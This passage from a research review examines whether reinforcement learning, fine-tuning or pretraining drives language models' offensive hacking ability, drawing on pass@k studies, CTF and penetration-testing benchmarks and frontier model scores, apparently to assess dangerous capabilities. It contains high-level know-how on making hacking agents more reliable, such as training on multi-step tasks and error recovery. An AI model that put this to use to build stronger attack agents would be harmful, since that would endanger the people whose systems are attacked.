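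Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, draws on reasoning the base model already has. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the score at both small and large k. But their reinforcement learning gave the model only one chance to answer before the reward, so it couldn't run a command, see an error and try something else. They suggested that training with many rounds of feedback might produce new abilities, and hacking agents are trained this way.

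### Longer training and more attempts

Some researchers replied that the training runs were too short. A team at Nvidia built ProRL, a method for training over thousands of steps, and argued that it expands what a small model can solve. Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, later tested this claim with thousands of attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once.

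Their results on logic puzzles show both effects. On one graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model succeeded on 96% of first attempts, against 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore seems to add some abilities, but it removes more than it adds.

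ProRL's gains also stopped after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got the same model to improve again by giving it 512 attempts at each training problem instead of 16. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average has an 8% chance of producing a success to learn from in 16 attempts, and a 92% chance in 512. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for addressing the same lack of successes with a curriculum. Both papers suggest that part of the apparent limit comes from how developers run the training.

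*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replies more directly to Yue and colleagues. Standard training uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and at that rate its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it fail other problems. Most of the training in a standard run is of this kind. A run could therefore produce real gains even though pass@256 falls.

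To look for those gains, they followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems dropped out of reach. Some turnover would happen by chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of showing no success in 256 attempts. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. (A model can learn from uniform failure if the reward for failing is −1 and the training program doesn't subtract the average. Training then makes the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else.)

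The researchers turned this idea into a training method, but the gains were small. On three of their four tests, it only matched the base model at 256 attempts or beat it by less than half a percentage point. On the fourth, a competition with 30 problems, it solved three more problems, raising the share solved from 53.3% to 63.3%. This is enough to reject the claim that RLVR can never expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't overturn most of what Yue and colleagues found about ordinary RLVR.

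### Agents that search for information

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied this question in agents in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. An agent's success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many times it can use its tools in each attempt. They therefore defined PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

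The extra dimension matters when one step depends on the result of another. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. An agent limited to one search can't do this however often it tries, unless it already knows part of the answer. Hacking is similar because what an agent finds on one machine determines what it should do next.

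The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with reinforcement learning. Both versions used the same 200 questions, so any difference between them should come from the training method. For SFT, the researchers built an example run for each question from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs held the evidence. For reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts per question and received a reward of 1 for each attempt whose final answer matched the correct one.

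The test had 100 problems in each of three groups, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

| Type of problem | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

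The last row shows the main result. With one attempt at each of these questions, the base model did slightly better than the model trained with reinforcement learning, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The two were about level at four attempts, and by 64 the trained model was ahead by four questions. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had expanded what the agent could do.

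The evidence that training added new abilities is weak. Compared with the base model, the trained model gained five problems and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The researchers resampled their data to estimate the uncertainty and got overlapping ranges of 2 to 8 for gains and 1 to 5 for losses. A copy of the model saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 problems, only one more than the base model. The base model also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of the five "new" problems.

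The comparison with SFT provides stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning solved nine problems that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that reinforcement learning did not. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, which is good evidence that the training method made a difference on these problems. But part of the gap comes from SFT falling below the base model, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved on the base model.

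Zhai and colleagues' result also doesn't show that SFT is generally worse at expanding the set of problems a model can solve. In mathematics, Wu and colleagues gave both methods the same training set and got the opposite result. On one test, SFT scored 66.9% with 256 attempts and reinforcement learning scored 55.2%, although reinforcement learning was ahead with one attempt, at 40.8% to 36.0%. The training examples may explain the disagreement. Zhai and colleagues built their SFT examples from a fixed template, and afterwards the SFT model tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning. More varied examples, or examples from a stronger model, might have widened the SFT model's range instead.

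On the five gained questions, the base model usually found the right name in its first search but then failed to use it. It reworded the first question, searched for something too specific or picked out the wrong name. The trained model began with nearly the same search and copied the right name into the next one. Zhai and colleagues describe this as reweighting, in which training makes some of the base model's existing strategies more likely. If so, a strategy that had been too rare to appear in 64 attempts became common enough to see, and whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

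The setting was also very different from hacking. The agent had one tool, chose among ten paragraphs for each question, and needed no more than two searches to answer it. Nobody tested a larger model.

### Varying pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together

Nobody outside a company can see all of a commercial model's pretraining data, so it is hard to know whether reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training very small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic story problems. They knew exactly what was in each model's training data and measured a problem's difficulty by its number of operations. They also checked every step of each solution, so a correct answer reached through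 faulty steps didn't count.

In one study, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems like those it had already seen, the model improved when given one attempt but not when given 128, as Yue and colleagues had also found. On harder problems, reinforcement learning raised the success rate within 128 attempts (pass@128) by up to 42%, provided that the model practiced on problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could already solve with enough attempts. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for practice on them to help in the same way.

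Their experiment on pretraining data is especially relevant to hacking. They moved the same arithmetic into a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, and varied how much of the new setting the model saw in pretraining. With none or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the skill transferred well, even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from the new setting had only two. Reinforcement learning could build long solutions from simple pieces only if pretraining had supplied those pieces.

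The mid-training experiments divided a fixed amount of computation between continued training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on the same range. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt scores on problems in that range, while heavy reinforcement learning gave the best results on harder problems.

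This would explain much of the disagreement. Competition mathematics is common in pretraining text, so a large model has little left to discover in it, and reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable. Reinforcement learning has more to add in a field where the model knows the parts but has rarely seen them combined. Hacking could well be such a field, since public text explains individual flaws at length but includes few complete attacks on a network. But the evidence comes from tiny models doing arithmetic, and there is no reason to expect the 1% threshold to hold for security text.

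Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only practised separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills after training, but in almost every case they failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a more positive result with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, using solution structures new to them.

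*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning improves a model's ability to combine skills only if the SFT examples already include some combinations, which could reconcile these results. When the examples included problems with two linked parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. When they included no linked problems, it brought no improvement, even though the model had mastered each part. Earlier work found that reinforcement learning can teach this kind of combination without such examples, so the condition may not be general. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills more than practice on individual skills improves the combined tasks.

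If these findings carry over to agents, training on software engineering could make a model much better at hacking, because it gives the model constant practice at combining steps. This is one of several possible explanations for Claude Opus 5's large gains in exploit development without training on cyber tasks.

### Why reliability alone can matter

The dispute matters for hacking because better reliability alone can turn failure into success, as the earlier ten-step example showed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the number in AISI's range The Last Ones, and that every step must succeed and the steps are independent. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack 0.90^32 of the time, or about 3%. If its success rate per step rises to 97%, it completes the attack 0.97^32 of the time, or about 38%, which is eleven times as often, without having learned any new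 kind of step.

Extra attempts can partly make up for lower reliability. The model with 90% reliability needs 86 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and the one with 97% needs seven. On a test range, the extra attempts only add to the cost. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team, so the attacker may not get even seven attempts.

Low reliability can also look like a missing ability. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time would complete all 32 steps about once in 90,000 attempts. An evaluator who ran it 256 times would almost certainly see no success and might conclude that the model could not carry out the attack. This makes pass@k on a complete attack a poor test of whether a model has learned anything new.

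Steps in a real attack are not independent, and a failed step need not end the attack. If the model with 90% reliability notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, its rate per step rises to 99% and it completes the attack 72% of the time. Error recovery is therefore very valuable, and reinforcement learning seems to improve it. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 runs of a tool-using agent after SFT with 100 runs after further reinforcement learning. The agent became better at solving a task after a failed command and at checking its own work. But recovery was still its weakest skill, and the researchers suspected that reinforcement learning alone might not fix this.

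Making the easy steps reliable is not enough when one step is very hard. By the same calculation, a model that succeeds 97% of the time at each of 31 steps and 1% of the time at the last one completes the attack about 0.4% of the time. Making the 31 easy steps perfect would only raise this to 1%. Raising it further depends on whether training can improve the hard step, such as developing an exploit for a well-protected program.

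### An experiment on security tasks

To settle the question for hacking, researchers would need to test each step of an attack separately, at several points in one model's training. They would ideally use a model whose developer publishes its checkpoints and training data. They would give the checkpoints from after pretraining, mid-training, SFT and reinforcement learning the same security tasks, tools and token budgets. The tasks would all need to be newer than the training data. The pretrained checkpoint would first need a little SFT on ordinary tool use, or the researchers might mistake its trouble with a command line for a lack of security skill.

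Some runs would start partway through an attack, with the earlier steps already complete, so that a model that fails at step 3 can still be tested on step 20. Testing single steps should also cost far less than full runs, which would make large numbers of attempts affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand full runs at that price would cost $168,000 for each checkpoint.

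Reinforcement learning mainly added reliability if the model could already perform nearly every step at least occasionally beforehand and performed the same steps more often afterwards. If the earlier model failed a step in all 3,000 attempts, its success rate on that step is probably below 0.1%, and a rate of 50% after reinforcement learning would be a new ability for practical purposes. The researchers should also vary T, because a model may fail a step only because it has too little room to test its guesses.

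Comparing checkpoints wouldn't show which part of the reinforcement learning was responsible. For that, researchers would have to train some copies of one model with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, all on the same ordinary programming problems, and repeat each run several times. They would also need more problems than Zhai and colleagues had. Five gains and one loss in 100 problems could easily be chance, but at the same rates 300 problems would give 15 gains and 3 losses, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

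## What open-model experiments show about each stage

Researchers can add a training stage to an open model and run the same test before and after, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models. Five projects from 2025 and 2026 did this with security training, on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Together they cover SFT, reinforcement learning and extra training on security text. None varied pretraining itself, so the closest available substitute is comparing models of different sizes.

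### Five projects

Three of the projects tested agents. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Random-Crypto, a large set of computer-generated puzzles about breaking weak encryption. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 486 runs in which larger open models had solved CTF tasks. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length before answering. The model then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, one on walkthroughs of attacks by human experts and one on live CTF tasks.

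The other two projects tested models that answer questions without using tools. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which went through mid-training on security text, then SFT, then RLVR. *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three stages for Alibaba's XekRung.

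In the table, agent tests require the model to complete a task with tools. In analysis tests, the model reads a text, such as a description of a flaw, and must give a specific answer, such as the type of programming mistake that caused the flaw. Multiple-choice tests mostly measure knowledge.

| Study | Training added | Test | Kind of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on puzzles | Random-Crypto, 8 attempts | Agent | 10% or 35% | 88% |
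| Muzsai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on puzzles | picoCTF, 8 attempts | Agent | 7% | 8% to 18% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 8B | SFT on successful runs | Three CTF sets, 1 attempt | Agent | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 14B | SFT on successful runs | Three CTF sets, 1 attempt | Agent | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 32B | SFT on successful runs | Three CTF sets, 1 attempt | Agent | 22.0% | 31.9% |
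| Kong and colleagues | SFT on walkthroughs | AutoPenBench, 3 attempts | Agent | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Kong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on walkthroughs | AutoPenBench, 3 attempts | Agent | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Kong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on live tasks | AutoPenBench, 3 attempts | Agent | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Kong and colleagues | Both kinds of reinforcement learning | AutoPenBench, 3 attempts | Agent | 3.0% | 24.2% |
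| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after SFT | Naming the weakness behind a flaw | Analysis | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after SFT | Finding attack techniques in a report | Analysis | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after SFT | Threat intelligence questions | Multiple choice | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning after SFT | CyberMetric | Multiple choice | 84.7% | 84.3% |
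| Zeng and colleagues | Mid-training, SFT and reinforcement learning | Average of 15 tests | Mostly multiple choice | 72.0% | 81.0% |

The studies used different tests and numbers of attempts, so the scores are only comparable within a study.

### Model size and learning from successful runs

Zhuo and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the five that varies both model size and training. They tested every model on 323 tasks from three existing CTF collections, which cover school to professional competitions. Training compensated for a considerable difference in size. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 32-billion model, and the trained 8-billion model came within about a point of the untrained 14-billion model.

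Whether training or model size mattered more depends on which we count first, as in the invented example of the two releases. The trained 32-billion model scored 18.6 points higher than the untrained 8-billion one. If we count training first, it accounts for 5.6 of those points (30%) and size for the other 13.0. If we count size first, it accounts for 8.7 points and training for 9.9 (53%). The shares differ because the same 486 runs helped the largest model more than the smaller ones.

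With more examples, most of this difference disappears. Zhuo and colleagues also report scores for Cyber-Zero, an earlier project that trained the same three models on 9,464 runs. Their scores rose by 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model gained only 1.5 points more than the smallest, compared with 4.3 points more in CTF-Dojo. This fits the idea that a larger model mainly learns faster. But Cyber-Zero's examples also differed in kind, because its creators generated them without running the real tasks. Even after this training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 23.2%, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter model without it.

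The trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 31.9%, higher than either of the larger models that produced its training examples (30.3% and 24.5%). Two likely reasons are that the researchers kept only runs that captured the flag, and that for some tasks they gave the larger models hints from human players' write-ups, then removed the hints from the examples. SFT therefore passed on skills from the larger models' training and from human experts. An experiment like this shows how much a small model can gain from good examples, but a developer whose model is already the strongest has no better model to copy.

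SFT did not help in Kong and colleagues' experiment. They trained a model on human walkthroughs, with reasoning added afterwards by another language model. The trained model still solved only one of the 33 tasks in AutoPenBench, a set of break-in exercises, and the share of intermediate steps it completed fell from 29.7% to 23.7%. The examples in CTF-Dojo showed models using the same kind of tools that the trained models later used in the tests, which may explain the different result. Zhai and colleagues' search experiment also showed that SFT on unsuitable examples can make an agent perform worse.

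### What reinforcement learning added to agents

After training, Muzsai and colleagues' model solved 88% of the easy Random-Crypto test puzzles within eight attempts. The starting point is less certain. The paper's text gives 35%, but its table of improvements implies 10%, which is what the untrained model scored on the full test set, including harder puzzles. The gain is large from either starting point. By comparison, an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters solved 18% of the full set. (This understates what size can do, since the larger model faced harder puzzles with prompts the researchers had tuned for the smaller one.)

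The trained model could solve most of the easy puzzles occasionally but still solved few of them consistently. The share it solved in at least five of its eight attempts rose from 2% to only 24%.

Part of the improvement during training came from learning to work with a tool, which SFT on ordinary example runs could also have taught. Before training, the model often wrote working code and then made up an answer instead of waiting for the code to run. The share of answers in the required format rose from 40% to almost 80% early in training, and the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, also mostly early on. The success rate on the training puzzles rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%. A model that already used tools well would probably have started higher and gained less.

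The Random-Crypto test puzzles come from the same 50 families as the training puzzles, with new keys and hidden strings, so solving them is weak evidence of general hacking skill. The picoCTF test is more informative because it covers web attacks, file forensics and other subjects as well as cryptography. The researchers trained one version of the model with hints throughout, one with hints only in the first half of training, and one without hints. The two versions with hints solved 18% of the 120 picoCTF tasks, about 13 tasks more than the untrained model. The version without hints gained about one task, although it was the most consistent on Random-Crypto. The picoCTF tasks left little room for improvement because 95 of them came with files that the agent could not handle well. Still, practice on one kind of security puzzle can help with others, and how much it helps seems to depend on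 the details of the training.

Muzsai and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice cryptography test, on which the version with hints in the first half rose from 4% to 19% and the others barely changed. These scores are a poor measure of knowledge. On a question with eight options and one right answer, a model that guesses at random eight times has a 66% chance of being right at least once, so a score of 19% means that the model usually failed to give a usable answer.

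Kong and colleagues compared two kinds of training more systematically. Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs rewarded the model for proposing the expert's next step, without running any commands. In the live tasks, the model ran commands on practice systems and saw the results. Without either kind of training, the model solved one AutoPenBench task. Each kind alone raised this to three, and both together raised it to eight. The researchers concluded that the two reinforce each other.

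This is plausible, since a model that has learned from experts should succeed more often in live practice. But the evidence for an extra benefit is only three tasks beyond the five we would expect if the two effects added up. Results on the 40 tasks of Cybench, a harder CTF set, showed no sign of an extra benefit. The untrained model solved three tasks, one kind of training alone raised this to five, the other raised it to four, and both together raised it to six, as we would expect from adding the separate gains.

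The overall improvement on AutoPenBench is better supported. If the trained model still solved the one task the untrained model could solve, it gained seven tasks and lost none, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The trained model also used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench, so its higher score there did not come from using more tokens during the test.

The share of intermediate steps the model completed on AutoPenBench rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%, while the number of tasks it finished rose from one to eight, though a model can finish a task while skipping some of the listed steps. Before this training, the model could apparently do much of the work but seldom finished a task, which is consistent with reinforcement learning making existing abilities more reliable. With three attempts per task, the experiment can't rule out that the training added new abilities.

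The model solved one task on AutoPenBench and three on Cybench after SFT on the same walkthroughs, compared with three and five after reinforcement learning on them. A difference of two tasks on each test is too small to rely on, especially since each method had only one training run.

### Security knowledge and analysis

Yang and colleagues compared the final version of their model with a copy saved after SFT, so the difference comes from reinforcement learning alone. Scores rose by 5.8 to 9.7 points on three analysis tests. The gain was 6.0 points on the one that uses 3,000 vulnerability records from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers chose to test the model on unseen data. On five multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.7. The score also fell by 2.9 points, or only about six of 200 questions, on a test that asks the model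 to combine several facts about an attack.

The knowledge tests are too insensitive to support the conclusion that knowledge comes from the earlier stages and reinforcement learning teaches a model to use it. Mid-training on 8 billion tokens of security text was the step most likely to add knowledge. Yet Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, an earlier Cisco model that also had this mid-training, scored about the same as Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four of the five tests. On SecEval, for example, Cisco's model scored 82.9% and Meta's 83.2%. Ordinary pretraining text seems to cover most of the material on these tests.

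On the analysis tests, the same Cisco model named the right weakness for 70.4% of flaws, compared with 53.1% for Meta's model. On the newer records, it scored 61.6%, compared with 47.3%. These gaps of 17 and 14 points are more than twice what reinforcement learning later added on the same tests. Mid-training probably accounts for much of the difference, but Cisco and Meta also used different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mid-training.

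Reinforcement learning did not improve Cisco's model more in security than in other skills. Scores rose by 10.2 points on competition mathematics and 13.7 on a set of hard reasoning problems. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score to trouble following instructions, not to missing knowledge or reasoning. Some of the gain in security analysis may also come from better instruction following, since those tests require an answer in a particular form too.

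Zeng and colleagues say that each of XekRung's training stages contributed to its results, but they give scores only for the starting model, Qwen3-8B, and the finished one. The finished model scores nine points higher on average across 15 tests, but three of those tests account for 58% of the total gain. The three cover types of analysis that XekRung was also trained on during reinforcement learning: naming the weakness behind a flaw, rating its severity and finding attack techniques in a report.

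Another 24% comes from a single multiple-choice test on threat intelligence, where the score rose from 37.6% to 70.5%. But Qwen3-8B scored 64.9% when Yang and colleagues gave it the same test. Most of that gain may therefore come from how Alibaba tested the starting model, such as the prompt it used or whether it let the model reason before answering. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning's score on this test also differs between reports, at 69.1% in Cisco's and 50.8% in Alibaba's. Scores on the 11 tests other than these four rose by an average of 2.2 points.

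XekRung's training included practice as an agent, but none of the 15 tests measures how well it works as one. The results are good evidence that a small model can improve a lot on the kinds of analysis it practises, but they provide no evidence about whether XekRung became better at breaking into systems.

### Limits that the projects share

It is still mostly unclear how much offensive capability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning, because all five projects started with models that were already pretrained. Even Cisco's mid-training used only 8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the more than 15 trillion Meta used to pretrain its Llama 3 models. A small amount of well-chosen text can clearly help with analysis, but none of the projects removed security text or code from pretraining to see which abilities a model would lose.

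Most of the starting models had also been post-trained already. Muzsai and colleagues used a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and Kong and colleagues used a model that had been trained to reason using a much larger model's output. The "before" scores in the table therefore include the effects of other developers' post-training. The gains show the effect of a little more post-training, and could greatly understate how much post-training as a whole contributes to hacking ability.

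None of the researchers gave two stages the same amount of compute either. Yang and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as relatively small in scale, while their SFT used about two million examples. A gain of six points from reinforcement learning and 17 from mid-training and other changes doesn't show which gives more per unit of compute. Finding out would require several runs that give each stage the same budget, then a repeat at a larger budget, since the better choice could change.

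Overlap between training and test material is another problem. Zhuo and colleagues removed three training tasks that also appeared in their tests. Kong and colleagues don't describe checking for overlap, although some of their walkthroughs come from Hack The Box, a training site that also ran one of the competitions Cybench draws its tasks from. Even if researchers check their own training data carefully, the starting models may have been trained on public solutions to old competition tasks during pretraining. A later stage could then seem to have taught a skill when it only made the model better at recalling a solution.

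The trained models were also far weaker than current commercial ones. The best solved 15% to 17.5% of Cybench, and commercial models have since reached 100%. The results are most relevant to how a model goes from almost no hacking ability to a little. A stronger model succeeds more often, so reinforcement learning may contribute more to it. But it may also contribute less, because a stronger model has already learned to handle tools and finish tasks. Learning those skills seems to explain much of the small models' improvement.

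### Whether a model has to practise hacking

All these projects trained their models on security material, so none shows whether such training is necessary. Zhuo and colleagues state that training on ordinary programming transfers poorly to security tasks, but report no experiment to support this. Claude Opus 5 improved at exploit development without training on cyber tasks, which suggests the opposite.

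An experiment with a larger open model shows that practice can transfer between quite different kinds of work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on 363 office tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets, searching for documents and managing calendars. They used SFT on another open model's successful runs, then reinforcement learning. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells such training data and environments and so has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

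| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (work with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real code) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The last two rows matter most here because the training included no software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks than before, too many to attribute to luck in the choice of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gain of 2.8 points amounts to two or three of the 89 tasks and could easily be noise. The training tasks also involved some command-line work, so Terminal-Bench 2 differed less from the training than it might seem. Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once and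 don't claim that the gains are statistically significant.

They then compared the model's runs before and after training. After training, the model ran a formal test of its own code in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%. It also repeated lookups less often and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In a Toolathlon task about an online shop, the untrained model inverted the formula for conversion rate and reported rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of the recorded events and got the formula right.

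These habits would help a hacking agent too, because it can fail for reasons that aren't specific to security. Kong and colleagues found that the models they tested on break-in tasks often failed because they couldn't recover from an error, handle a plan with many steps or interpret a tool's output correctly.

The experiment gives only partial evidence about which training stage produced the new habits. Before training, the model completed only 16.8% of the training tasks at least once in four attempts. Reinforcement learning would have had few successes to learn from, so the researchers used SFT first. Muzsai and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by training only on easy puzzles.

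Surge AI's own post about the experiment describes some differences between the model after SFT alone and the model after SFT and reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to compare several library reports and write a list of changes to the catalogue. After SFT alone, it gathered the right evidence but stopped without writing the file. After reinforcement learning as well, it recovered from an early mistake, wrote the file and checked it. The post gives this as an example of a wider pattern. The pattern resembles Kong and colleagues' result, in which the model finished many more tasks while completing only slightly more of the intermediate steps.

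Researchers could first test whether this kind of practice improves hacking by giving the two versions of Mehta and colleagues' model a set of recent CTF tasks. This would require no further training. If the score rose, it would show that a developer can improve a model's hacking ability without security tasks. If it didn't, office work might be too different from hacking, and the next step would be to repeat the test after practice on programming.

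The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 left open whether a model can learn to turn a flaw into a complete exploit without practising it, and CTF tasks could not settle this. A weak open model would probably fail every time, with or without practice on other tasks. To see whether that practice moved a model closer to a working exploit, researchers would need one of the strongest open models and a test like ExploitBench that gives credit for partial progress.

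## What comparisons of frontier models and checkpoints show

The small open models in those experiments couldn't write a browser exploit, so the experiments can't show where that ability comes from. Outsiders can't retrain the strongest models, so they have to look for pairs of models that differ in as few ways as possible. Such a pair is a natural experiment, a comparison nobody designed in which one thing happened to change much more than the rest, but it is hard to work out what else changed.

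### More pretraining or more reasoning in early 2025

Around the start of 2025, OpenAI was improving its models in two fairly separate ways. Those models are now obsolete, but the two approaches have rarely been as easy to tell apart since.

OpenAI scaled up pretraining for GPT-4.5 beyond that of its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the company's largest model up to then. OpenAI (2025) post-trained it with some new techniques, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects which answers people prefer. It had used similar methods for GPT-4o.

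The other approach was to train models to reason. According to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI trained its o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on the models' written reasoning. The first o-series models were o1-preview and o1.

In its CTF tests, OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each task. It gave o1 twelve attempts, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each.

| Level of CTF task | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
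|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 19% | 50% | 46% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 1% | 16% | 13% |

The extra attempts explain very little of the gap. On average, an eleventh or twelfth attempt can't add more than each of the first ten did, so two more attempts would have raised GPT-4o's high-school score from 19% to 23% at most. The reasoning models were clearly better, but OpenAI did not disclose which pretrained model it built o1 on, so reasoning training may not account for the whole difference. The table also shows that a later model isn't always better, since o1 came out after o1-preview but solved only about half as many collegiate tasks.

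OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model Low for cybersecurity, the lowest of four grades. So a large increase in pretraining, with post-training much like GPT-4o's, did not produce a model that OpenAI considered a serious hacking risk. But a grade is much less precise than a score. GPT-4.5 could have improved a good deal on GPT-4o and still been rated Low, and the early reasoning models might have been rated Low too. OpenAI also revised its rating system before it released o3 in April 2025, so the grades of GPT-4.5 and o3 aren't comparable. The evidence slightly favours reasoning training as the main source of the early gains, though even the best of these models failed most professional tasks at the time.

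The steepest gains, however, came in the second half of 2025, months after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most models still below 25% in late 2024. According to Millidge, developers began training models heavily on agentic coding in 2025. The timing suggests that practice at long tasks with tools mattered more than practice at reasoning through a single question, but developers also improved pretraining and the software around their models that year.

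### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

One of the fastest gains of that period came within a single model family. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on CTF tasks in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

The short gap between releases doesn't establish that training after pretraining caused the improvement, even though three months seems too little time to plan and pretrain a new model. Companies prepare several models at once, so release dates don't show when the work began, and OpenAI did not disclose whether the two models share a pretrained base. Even if they do, the newer model is both a later version and part of OpenAI's coding line, so the comparison mixes two changes. If hacking ability follows from programming skill, a coding model should beat a general one on CTF tasks even without any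 progress between the two releases.

OpenAI's scoring method also makes the jump look larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI mostly runs only the professional tier of these tasks and reports pass@12, the share of tasks solved at least once in 12 attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, a pass@12 of 27% would mean a success rate of 2.6% per attempt, and 76% would mean 11%. At those rates, the model became about four times as reliable but still failed on most attempts. The rates are only illustrative because real tasks vary in difficulty.

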